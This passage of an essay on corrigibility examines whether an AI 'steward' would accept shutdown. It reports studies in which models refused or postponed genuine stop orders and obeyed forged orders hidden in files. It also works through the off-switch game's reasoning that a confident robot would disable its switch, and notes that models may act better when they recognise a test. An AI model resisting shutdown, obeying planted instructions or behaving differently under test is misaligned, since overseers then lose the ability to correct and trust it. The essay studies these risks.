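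*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how current models respond to shutdown requests. The researchers inserted a request into records of unfinished programming work and let the model check whether it came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, seven models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the type of task. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 percent on one set of tasks. No model complied in every scenario.

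Some models confirmed that the order to stop was genuine but carried on anyway, saying they had work to finish. In the sessions taken from real developers' work, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the order. Some of these may have been confusion, since in almost a fifth of all failures in those sessions the model seemed to agree to stop but chose the command for postponing. A steward's work would never be finished, so it would always have that reason to continue. If 10,000 copies were ordered to stop, even a 1 percent failure rate would leave about 100 running.

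A forged order could also stop a steward. In a version of the test that gave models no way to verify orders, Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, while Qwen ignored all of them but also disobeyed many genuine ones. Someone planning an attack would have a strong motive to forge such an order. Verification reduces that risk but does not protect against a mistaken order, or one that a terrorist forces an official to give. A corrigible steward would obey either order even if the danger it was guarding against were real, so its overseers would need a quick way to restart it.

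### The off-switch game

A steward might also accept shutdown because it is unsure of its own judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

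Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, and π(*U*) the chance that the human allows an action of that value. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = average of [π(*U*) × *U*] − the larger of (average of *U*) and 0

Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A human who always chose correctly would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting for the human's decision would be worth 8 on average. If the human chose wrongly a fraction *q* of the time, waiting would be worth 8 − 12*q*, which is better than acting at once as long as *q* is less than a third.

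Now suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*q*, where *q* is the probability that the human is wrong, so the robot should wait only if *q* is less than about 2 percent. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of human error is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

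A steward might come to see its overseers in much the same way. It would grow more certain as it gathered evidence, and it would often know more than they did. Its makers could keep it uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies. They also found that this loss grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

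In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide what to do. A steward with cameras everywhere would have many such sources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on who has which information as well as on how accurate the robot's confidence is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to a human and a machine that observe different things, as a steward and its overseers would.

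This limit works only through the steward's own reasoning, so nobody outside enforces it. The game also assumes that shutdown is harmless. If a plague were about to spread, shutting down the steward could lead to billions of deaths. A steward that trusted its own estimate would then have the strongest reason to resist shutdown when it believed the danger was greatest.

### A pause commitment that its author rewrote

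The people who run a steward could also change its limits. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks is a recent example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will also delay until its own measures match theirs. The company recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

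Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. These are serious reasons, and the company made the change openly. But thezvi reported in a blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

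Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting a separate trust. No outside body has to agree. In April the company gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This improves oversight, but it does not let the trust block a change to the policy.

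A steward's operators could face the same pressures. They might promise to switch it off after ten years, then find that their tests were inconclusive and that a rival country was building its own. Rewriting the promise might seem responsible to them. If they needed the consent of someone who did not run the steward to change it, they would at least have to persuade that person.

### Whether a machine's limits are easier to fix

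Defenders of an AI steward can reply that its developers can inspect and repair its limits in ways that nobody could with a human ruler's. They can run a shutdown test 63,000 times, retrain a model that fails and test it again, whereas the Romans had no way to test whether Caesar would step down before they gave him an army. Goertzel himself says people should get a feel for how the AI nanny behaves before giving it much power.

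Some evidence suggests that clearer instructions make models less likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time to finish a list of mathematics problems. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake.

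Mathematical guarantees may help too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove a limit on the probability of a safety violation if the system has learned its values and plans its actions accurately enough. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for making a system with any goal accept changes to that goal. No constitution can provide a comparable proof about a president. However, developers would have to show that a real steward met the proof's conditions.

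Tests also have limits. A model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Biyani and colleagues reduced this problem by using real developers' conversations, which outside judges found harder to identify as tests. But no test can fully reproduce the situation of a steward that receives a genuine order to stop after guarding the world for decades.

Defenders of an AI steward are probably right that developers could make it more willing to give up power than many rulers have been. But people who can repair the steward's limits can usually remove them too. A perfectly corrigible steward would stop when its overseers told it to, but it would also start watching their political opponents if they told it to.
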